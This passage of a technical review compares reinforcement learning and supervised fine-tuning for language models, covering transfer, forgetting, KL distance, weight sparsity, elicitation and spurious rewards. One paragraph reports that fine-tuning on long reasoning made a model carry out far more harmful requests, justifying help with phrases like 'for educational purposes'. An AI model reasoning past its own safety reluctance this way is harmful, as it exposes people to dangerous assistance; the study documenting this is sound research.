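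A weak model gained much less from the same solutions. After eight passes over the mathematics data, Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500, though it improved on MMLU-Pro. In one answer it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Size alone doesn't explain the smaller gains, because a 20-billion-parameter model that started out worse at mathematics than Qwen3-14B-Base gained almost nothing in mathematics from training on Countdown.

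SFT on long reasoning also made the models less safe. On a set of 300 harmful requests, the share that Qwen3-14B-Base fully carried out rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning raised it only to 23.3%. The trained model's responses often began by noting the danger, then justified helping with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist past obstacles, including its own reluctance to help. They report no such test for models trained with RL, so it isn't clear whether RL on the same problems would avoid this.

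Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on reasoning, using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT scored 66.0% against GRPO's 19.7% on AIME, and 63.3% against 51.2% on the science test. But SFT was copying a larger model that already reasoned well, and the GRPO run was weak, improving the AIME score by only 5 points. Huan and colleagues got far larger gains in mathematics from RL on the same base model, though on a different set of benchmarks. Ren and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish a general advantage for SFT, since they did not match total compute.

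### Why the results differ

All three studies used the same problems for both methods, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Chaudhry | Hou and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers for SFT | The untrained base model | Mostly the RL-trained model | A larger model |
| Total answers | Equal on two of three sets, before RFT discarded the wrong ones | Equal | Not equal |
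| Correct answers | Not equal | Equal | Not equal |
| Compute | Not equal | Roughly equal in training, leaving out the RL run that SFT depended on | Equal number of updates only |
| Tested on | The same kind of puzzle | Mostly other subjects | Mathematics and other subjects |
| Result | GRPO ahead by 8 to 11 points | About equal | SFT ahead on reasoning |

The studies probably disagree mainly because their SFT answers came from different sources. In Chaudhry's study, SFT could only copy what the base model already did, and the base model rarely solved hard puzzles. Hou and colleagues gave SFT answers from a model that had already been through RL, so SFT could copy the improvements RL had produced. When the answers came from a capable enough source, even one per problem brought SFT level with RL in mathematics.

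The number of problems may matter too. Chaudhry used at most 100, while Hou and colleagues used more than 17,000. After several passes over correct answers to 100 puzzles, a model has little left to learn from them. The two studies also measured different things. RL's clearest lead was on new puzzles of the same kind, which is weak evidence about transfer to other subjects.

Chaudhry could separate these explanations by training a fresh copy of the base model on 19,200 answers from the finished GRPO model. If the copy scored about 78%, RL's advantage would come from finding good answers, which SFT can then learn just as well. If it stayed near 67%, the advantage would have to come from how RL learns from its answers, such as by making the wrong ones less likely. The results from Hou and colleagues suggest the copy would score close to 78%.

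## Whether staying close to the original model explains transfer

When Huan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, RL changed its output much less than SFT did, and the RL model also did far better outside mathematics. A popular explanation is that RL preserves more of what the model could already do because it can reach a high reward with a smaller change. In on-policy RL, the model learns only from answers it already gives at least occasionally, and training makes the successful ones more common. SFT pulls the model towards the text in its dataset, which may be text the model would almost never write.

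### The nearest policy that succeeds

The KL-penalised objective expresses this idea exactly. Define a new distribution by multiplying the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. With this in place of the reward, the objective for one prompt becomes

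$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which makes the last term zero. Korbak and co-authors interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Suppose a model is right 25% of the time and a right answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer earns 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the evidence multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to 71%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability rises to 99.99%. In both cases, the relative odds of any two right answers stay the same.

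With a pass/fail reward, we can also ask which policy is nearest to the original among all those that never fail. Let $S$ be the set of passing answers and $p$ the original model's chance of giving one. A policy $q$ that always succeeds puts all its probability on $S$, where $\pi_0(y) = p\,\pi_0(y \mid S)$. Its distance from the original is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_{y\in S} q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p\,\pi_0(y\mid S)} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log_2 p.$$

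Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q$ is the original model conditioned on success. The smallest possible divergence from the original model is therefore $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 2 bits at a 25% success rate and 6.6 bits at 1%. Asking the original model repeatedly and keeping the first answer that passes samples from this policy without training.

For example, suppose a model writes right answer A 15% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. The nearest policy that always answers correctly writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, and is 2 bits from the original model. If SFT teaches the model always to write B, the model moves 3.3 bits. If SFT teaches a model always to write a right answer that it originally gave only once in a thousand attempts, the model moves about 10 bits.

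Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under two main conditions, policy gradients converge to the policy nearest the original model among those that solve the task. The policies the model can represent must form an exponential family, and each update must move the model almost all the way to the distribution of its currently successful outputs. Real training need not end at that nearest policy. Neural networks do not generally meet the first condition, as the researchers acknowledge, and ordinary updates are too small to meet the second.

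Small steps can favour the most common right answer. In the example, suppose the trainer adjusts one number per answer by plain gradient ascent, with no KL penalty. Each step raises A's number more than B's because the model samples A more often. When the model is right 99% of the time, it writes A about 87% of the time and B about 12%, and further training keeps moving it towards A alone. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that a simplified language model trained without a KL penalty collapses to the valid strategies it was initially most likely to use. A policy that always writes A is 2.7 bits from the original, so RL can miss the nearest policy and still stay fairly close to the original.

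These results concern only the prompts used in training. Experiments are needed to determine whether a small change on those prompts also means a small change on other tasks.

### Distance and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. RL used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting in the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and programming, and in the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that RL and SFT achieved between learning the new task and retaining old ones. As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL models' scores on old tasks barely changed, while the SFT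 models' scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

The team needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they switched to a small image classifier. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on telling odd digits from even ones. As in writing, many answers could be correct, because any digit that was odd or even to match the picture counted. A picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

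A quadratic curve based on KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and RL and SFT models fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

This KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, whereas the proofs above concern $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The two can differ greatly, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ explained 93% of the variation in the image experiment, so the difference in direction probably matters little there.

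The team then built a version of SFT to stay as close as possible to the original classifier. For each digit, they took the original classifier's probabilities, removed the labels of the wrong kind, rescaled the rest and drew training labels from the result. This is the same conditioning formula as before. The classifier trained on these labels forgot less than the RL one, which is strong evidence that RL is not inherently better at preserving old abilities, at least in this small setting. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Hou and colleagues later found that SFT on such answers reproduced RL's transfer too.

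### Fresh answers or the KL penalty

RL differs from SFT in training on the model's own current answers, usually penalising wrong answers, and sometimes including a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the first two differences separately on the chemistry task and found that the source of the answers mattered more than the penalty for wrong ones. A method that reinforced the model's own correct answers and ignored the wrong ones, like online RFT, behaved much like GRPO. Another method, which learned from both right and wrong answers taken from other models, behaved much like SFT.

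Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested this on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge, or the number game Countdown. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as mathematics and two sets of safety questions. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell shows the change on the trained task, then the average change on the others, in percentage points.

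| Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

REINFORCE is a plain policy gradient method with no baseline, so with rewards of 0 and 1 it never penalises a wrong answer. It learned less than GRPO but forgot far less than SFT. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when the team trained Llama models to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, so the penalty can't be the main reason that RL forgets less.

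The answers also have to be resampled during training. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the original model and ran SFT on the correct ones for two passes, but the model still forgot a great deal. When they sampled new answers at the start of each pass, the model forgot little or nothing and was at least about as accurate on the trained task as after SFT on the larger model's answers.

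The failure with old answers is surprising, because correct answers from the original model are samples from the nearest successful policy. In the image experiment, SFT on such samples worked better than RL. The results probably differ because a classifier has only ten possible labels, while a language model can write a nearly unlimited number of answers. Five samples represent that distribution poorly, and repeated training on them pulls the model towards their exact wording. The measurements fit this explanation. Training the smallest Llama model on instructions moved it far from the original even when it used the model's own old answers, with a KL divergence of 52.4, compared with 61.1 for the larger model's answers and only 2.6 for GRPO.

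### How far the distance rule holds

KL divergence was a weaker guide to forgetting in these experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across the two smallest models. GRPO always had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop for a given model and task, as the rule predicts. But in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the higher KL forgot less. Training the smaller Qwen model on general knowledge with its own old answers produced a KL of only 3.0 but lowered its scores on other tasks by 14.0 points, while training it on instructions in the same way produced a KL of 25.0 and lowered them by 3.0 points. KL divergence seems to separate RL from SFT well, but it doesn't reliably predict how much a model will forget.

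Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a stronger exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and found that the RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model, despite a larger KL divergence from the original. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model used for the task, compared with 52% for SFT. But they measured KL on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' rule concerns KL on the new task. Their RL run also started from the SFT model, so it isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

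The theory does not guarantee that RL forgets less either. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is now the ideal policy, and this penalises the model heavily for missing anything the ideal policy does. RL minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which lets the model concentrate on one kind of answer and drop the rest, so on this reasoning RL should forget more.

Chen and colleagues simulated RL and SFT with bell curves, where one peak of the ideal policy represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. When the policy was a single peak, RL forgot slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak compared with 0.64 for SFT. When the policy had two peaks, RL could move one to the new task and leave the other in place, so it lost almost nothing, while SFT lost 0.12. The two-peak case is more realistic because a pretrained model has many kinds of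 behaviour. RL also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the policy did at the start.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar two-peak model and proves that SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old peak, even if the model starts with a perfect copy of it. If old examples make up a fifth of the data, the old peak keeps a fifth of the probability. RL barely disturbs the old peak in this theory, but the theory assumes that RL's target includes the old behaviour, which partly builds in the result.

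### What changes inside the network

If RL makes only small changes to behaviour, it may also reuse more of the model's internal features. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for this with a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the internal activity of several models using one shared list of features. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems as Huan and colleagues, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or SFT on a larger model's solutions. SFT produced many features that were almost unique to the trained model and suppressed some of the original ones. RL produced few new features and mostly changed the strength of existing ones. The two methods trained on solutions from different models, so the source of the solutions could explain this difference.

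The team also changed features directly. They collected questions from five benchmarks outside mathematics that the original model got wrong and the RL model got right, then looked for features that were more active in the RL model across all five. They found 50 such features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Switching these features off made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Setting them to a high value in the original models made those models answer 12% to 56% correctly. The effects also appeared on two benchmarks not used to choose the features.

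This is better evidence than a correlation, but the choice of questions exaggerates it. The RL model started at 100% on these questions and the original at 0%, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. A model that switched from its wrong answer to a random guess would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Guessing could explain many of the smaller gains, but the 56% on a science benchmark is hard to explain this way. Repeating the test with randomly chosen features, and on questions the original model got right, would show whether these features control generalisation.

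In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after RL and found that 68% to 96% had not changed. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. The weights changed by RL were spread over nearly every layer, and the updates had almost full rank, unlike those of a low-rank adapter. Full rank is not a requirement, however, since adapters with very few trained parameters can also work. When the team repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly identical models that scored as well or slightly better.

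The source of the answers also mattered most for how many weights changed. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, and removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from GRPO hardly affected the share it left unchanged.

However, much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight is lost in rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while one step at a typical RL learning rate is about 0.000003. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format and got the same performance with no sparsity.

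Rounding may not be the whole explanation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a measure suited to bfloat16 and still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. They point out that common training software accumulates small changes in a more precise format, so a weight that kept moving in one direction would eventually cross the threshold. Five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms also changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

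Despite that overlap, the runs may not have learned the same thing. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates of different RL models and found them nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. It also found that more weights change as training continues. Sparse updates are a sign that RL makes small changes, but they don't explain well why it preserves abilities, since models trained without rounding perform just as well.

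### Keeping old abilities and gaining new ones

The evidence that RL stays close to the original model explains what the model retains much better than what it gains. A model with no fine-tuning has a KL divergence of zero from the original, so it forgets nothing and gains nothing. Staying close can therefore prevent scores from falling below the original model's, but something else must explain any improvement.

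This difference matters for the experiments that established RL's reputation. In the text navigation task of Chu and colleagues, RL finished 90.5 points ahead of SFT under the new rule, because SFT lost 79.5 points from the starting score and RL gained 11. SFT's loss accounted for 65% to 88% of the gap in all four of their tests with changed rules. It also accounted for most of the gap on the non-reasoning tasks in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, where SFT lost 24.6 points and RL gained 7.5. Staying closer to the original model could explain much of RL's lead in these tests. But when Chu and colleagues changed only the appearance of the cards or the city, RL's gain accounted for most of the gap, which staying close to the original model can't explain.

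Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of when such gains occur. In their simplified model, a policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL removes strategies that fail in training and keeps the original model's relative probabilities for the rest. Suppose a model uses algebra 30% of the time, trial and error 20% and estimation 50%, and only estimation fails on the training problems. If RL with a very weak KL penalty makes the same change on every task, the model will use algebra 60% of the time, trial and error 40% and estimation never. Its chance of choosing the right strategy then rises from 30% to 60% on a new task that needs algebra, but falls from 50% to zero on one that needs estimation. The KL divergence from the original model is 1 bit in both cases, so distance alone can't determine whether training helps.

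Cheng and colleagues also found that RL does not always preserve other abilities. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. SFT's effects also depended on the model. After SFT on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse at everything outside mathematics. Qwen got worse at many tasks too, but it scored higher than its RL-trained versions on a difficult science test. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the larger Qwen model's strategies suited the smaller Qwen model better than Gemma.

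## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

The fact that an RL-trained model stays close to the original doesn't explain its gains. RL might teach a model to do something it couldn't do before, or it might make the model do reliably what it already did occasionally. Researchers call the second possibility elicitation.

The meaning of a sample-efficiency figure depends on whether RL adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable. Suppose RL on 100 problems raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 80%. If the model could already solve most of the test problems occasionally, then pretraining had supplied the skill and the 100 problems made it reliable. The figure is then of little use for estimating how many problems RL would need to teach a skill the model lacks, because successes would be so rare that the rewards would carry almost no information.

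### More reliable, on fewer problems

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), in which Yue, Chen and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem before and after RL. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with published versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They made similar comparisons in programming and on mathematics problems with images.

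The RL models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models matched and then surpassed them. On the Minerva benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, the original 32-billion-parameter model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than that of its RL-trained version.

Training can raise a model's accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model tries algebra 80% of the time and draws a diagram 20% of the time. Of ten problems, eight need algebra and two need a diagram, and the right method always works. The model's accuracy on one attempt is 68%, and with enough attempts it solves all ten. If it can't tell which problems need which method, RL will favour algebra, because algebra earns more reward on average. Once the model always uses algebra, its accuracy is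 80%, but it can't solve the other two problems however many attempts it makes.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table shows the percentage solved.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
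| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the useful learning happened in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 on new problems fell by less than a point. The narrowing came mostly later, as the model kept training on the same 2,000 problems (450 steps of 128 prompts is nearly 29 passes). Five other RL algorithms gave similar results, and three of them matched or slightly exceeded the original model's pass@256 on new problems. This experiment is therefore only modest evidence that RL shrinks what a model can do, but better evidence that RL didn't expand it, since one-attempt accuracy more than doubled while pass@256 barely changed.

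The RL model also solved almost no individual problems that the original model missed. On the 2024 AIME competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the RL model solved 20, only one of which the original had missed. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its original model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can show new abilities when a model acquires them.

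### Objections to counting many attempts

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems with easily guessed answers, the researchers found that the original model had sound solutions for 5 of 6 problems and the RL model for 4 of 6. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming results are also evidence against luck, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

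A more serious objection is that ordinary RL training hardly tries to extend coverage. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ changes its pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With 256 attempts, this rate is about 198 when $p$ is 0.1%, but practically zero when $p$ is one in eight. So if a model solves a problem in even one of eight rollouts, it would usually solve it within 256 attempts without further training. More training on that problem can make the model's answers less varied but can hardly add to its coverage. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this overtraining in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%,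 while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They argue that the fall hides real gains. During training, the model began solving some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no correct rollouts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

Neither result settles whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so some problems counted as unsolvable would be solved on a second test without any training. When every rollout is wrong, an update can only make those wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability to other answers, including right ones that the model may already have given very rarely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes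 the lost coverage to problems that the original model solves only occasionally and proposes a method to protect them, but it doesn't claim that the method finds solutions the original model lacked.

Yue and colleagues also tested fairly short training on narrow data and left open whether more RL would overtake the original model. NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) tried longer training. *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes more than 3,000 steps of RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, across five kinds of task. To keep the model from settling too early, the team periodically reset the reference model used for the KL penalty and skipped prompts that gave no signal. Both pass@1 and pass@k kept improving on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, and the model's answers shared fewer phrases with pretraining text.

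This is the main experimental evidence that RL can widen coverage, and it makes the general claim that RL never adds anything hard to defend. But less familiar wording is not in itself a new ability, and a small model may have more left to learn than a large one. The gains from prolonged training eventually levelled off, and NVIDIA then turned to sampling more rollouts per prompt in a follow-up called BroRL.

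### New abilities from more reliable steps

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because making a model more reliable at single steps can give it what is in practice a new ability, solving long problems that were previously out of reach. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem on its first attempt 36% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

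*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives this explanation and calls the rapid fall in success over long chains a multiplicative barrier. An experiment by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning or Memorization?* fits this explanation. They generated arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them, with partial credit for answers close to the right one. On 300 new problems, the trained model's average score rose above the original model's best score in 16 attempts. The original was already good at short calculations, and RL seems to have helped it chain them together. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trained model's average never exceeded the original's best of 16. However, the best of 16 attempts is an easier standard to beat than the best of the 256 or 1,024 that Yue and colleagues allowed.

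Other work from 2026 disagrees about what RL changes inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes which answers a model gives but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that RL builds real reasoning ability in smaller models but mainly makes sampling more efficient at 32 billion parameters. Its evidence includes a 7-billion-parameter model that scored higher on unseen GSM8K problems (74%) than on problems from its training data (67%). This is evidence against memorisation, but the two sets differ in difficulty, and a good score on new problems doesn't show whether the model acquired the skill during RL or before it.

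### One training problem

If RL mostly elicits what a model can already do, very little training data should be enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports the best-known case. RL on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. RL on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% on MATH500 and an average of 35.9%.

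Training on another problem, an easy one, worked about as well. It asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The dataset gives the answer as 12.8. The untrained model usually got every step before the cube root right. Its answers to that last step varied, but 58% were 12.7. The model can't have learned much mathematics from this problem, but training on it still doubled the model's accuracy on hundreds of others.

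The researchers repeated the training with different answers marked as correct. All of these runs also included a small bonus for varied output, and the last row of the table shows the effect of that bonus alone.

| Answer that earned the reward | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0 |
| 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8 |
| 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4 |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave | 57.0 |
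| 929,725, a wrong answer it would hardly ever give | 64.4 |
| None, only the bonus for variety | 63.4 |

About 27 of the 39 points therefore came without any information about the answer. Much of this gain probably came from correcting how the model answered. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. The researchers think that fixing the format also explains much of the gain from larger training sets, although training on the sail problem added something beyond that. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had fewer such faults before training, gained only 5 points from training on the same problem and 2.4 points from training on all 1,209.

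Training on a single prompt can still take many rollouts, and the sail problem's best score came after about 1.9 million. Hu and colleagues used far fewer when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on one problem with one rollout per update. After about 200 updates, its accuracy on the MATH test set had risen from roughly 2% to 40%. Two hundred pass/fail verdicts contain at most 200 bits of information, so the model must have had nearly all of that ability already. An OLMo model of similar size learned to solve its training problem but did not improve on the test set, so training on a single problem only helps if the model already has a suitable ability to elicit.

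The choice of problem also seems to affect transfer between subjects. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects worked better.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

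| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing; a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and often made them worse. Qwen models were the standard choice for RL research at the time, so these results cast doubt on many papers that had reported gains from weak rewards.

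Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, or half of the gain. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 22 points.

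### Why a coin flip can help

Under random rewards, the upward and downward updates to each answer's probability should cancel out. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each token's probability can move in one round, typically to 20% above or below its old value. Once a token's probability has risen past its limit, further upward updates have no effect, but downward ones still do. This holds back a token with a probability of 5%, whose limit is 6%, but not one at 85%, whose limit would be 102%. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already does often. When the team removed it, some runs improved and others got worse, depending on chance.

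*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite. In its runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Random rewards also raised the accuracy of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but training without clipping then became unstable and accuracy collapsed.

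They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already right. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct answers a combined advantage of 3 (before dividing by the standard deviation). According to their formula, random rewards reduce this by 3 on average, to zero. If only 8 are correct, the combined advantage falls from 4 to zero on average. The formula can explain why random rewards disturb strong models less, but not why those models' accuracy should rise.

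Wu and colleagues argue that MATH-500 is an unreliable test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the model evidently saw many of the questions and their answers in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each question, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse.

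Chen, Li and colleagues reply that the distilled Llama model also gained, and that a smaller Qwen model gained little despite probable contamination. The Llama result is weak evidence, because they report signs of contamination in both the Llama model and the teacher used for the distilled version. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network, but it assumes that a question was leaked whenever a model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the paper tries to explain.

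Answer format is the simplest explanation for the gains from RL, and it probably accounts for much of them. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's standard chat formatting sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the score it had without that formatting. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reasonably ask that RL at least beat showing the original model a few worked examples, which requires no training.

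These explanations can all be partly true, since a model can already produce recalled answers, code and a readable format before reinforcement learning. But the choice of reward still matters. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Chaudhry's controls on newly generated puzzles also support this. Accuracy rose with correct rewards and fell with random ones, though the original model still solved slightly more puzzles when given 64 attempts.

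### Proofs of open problems

Most of these experiments used models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and problems with known answers. During 2026, AI systems proved long-open mathematical results. A system can't have recalled a proof from its pretraining text if nobody had proved the result before, so elicitation here would have to mean more than retrieving known answers.

Such a proof wouldn't show how much RL contributed, though. The system combines pretraining, fine-tuning and a lot of computation on each problem, and pretraining alone might have supplied every idea that the proof combined. It is more useful to ask what a model can do within a practical compute budget than whether the original model could eventually have written the proof. As Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts.

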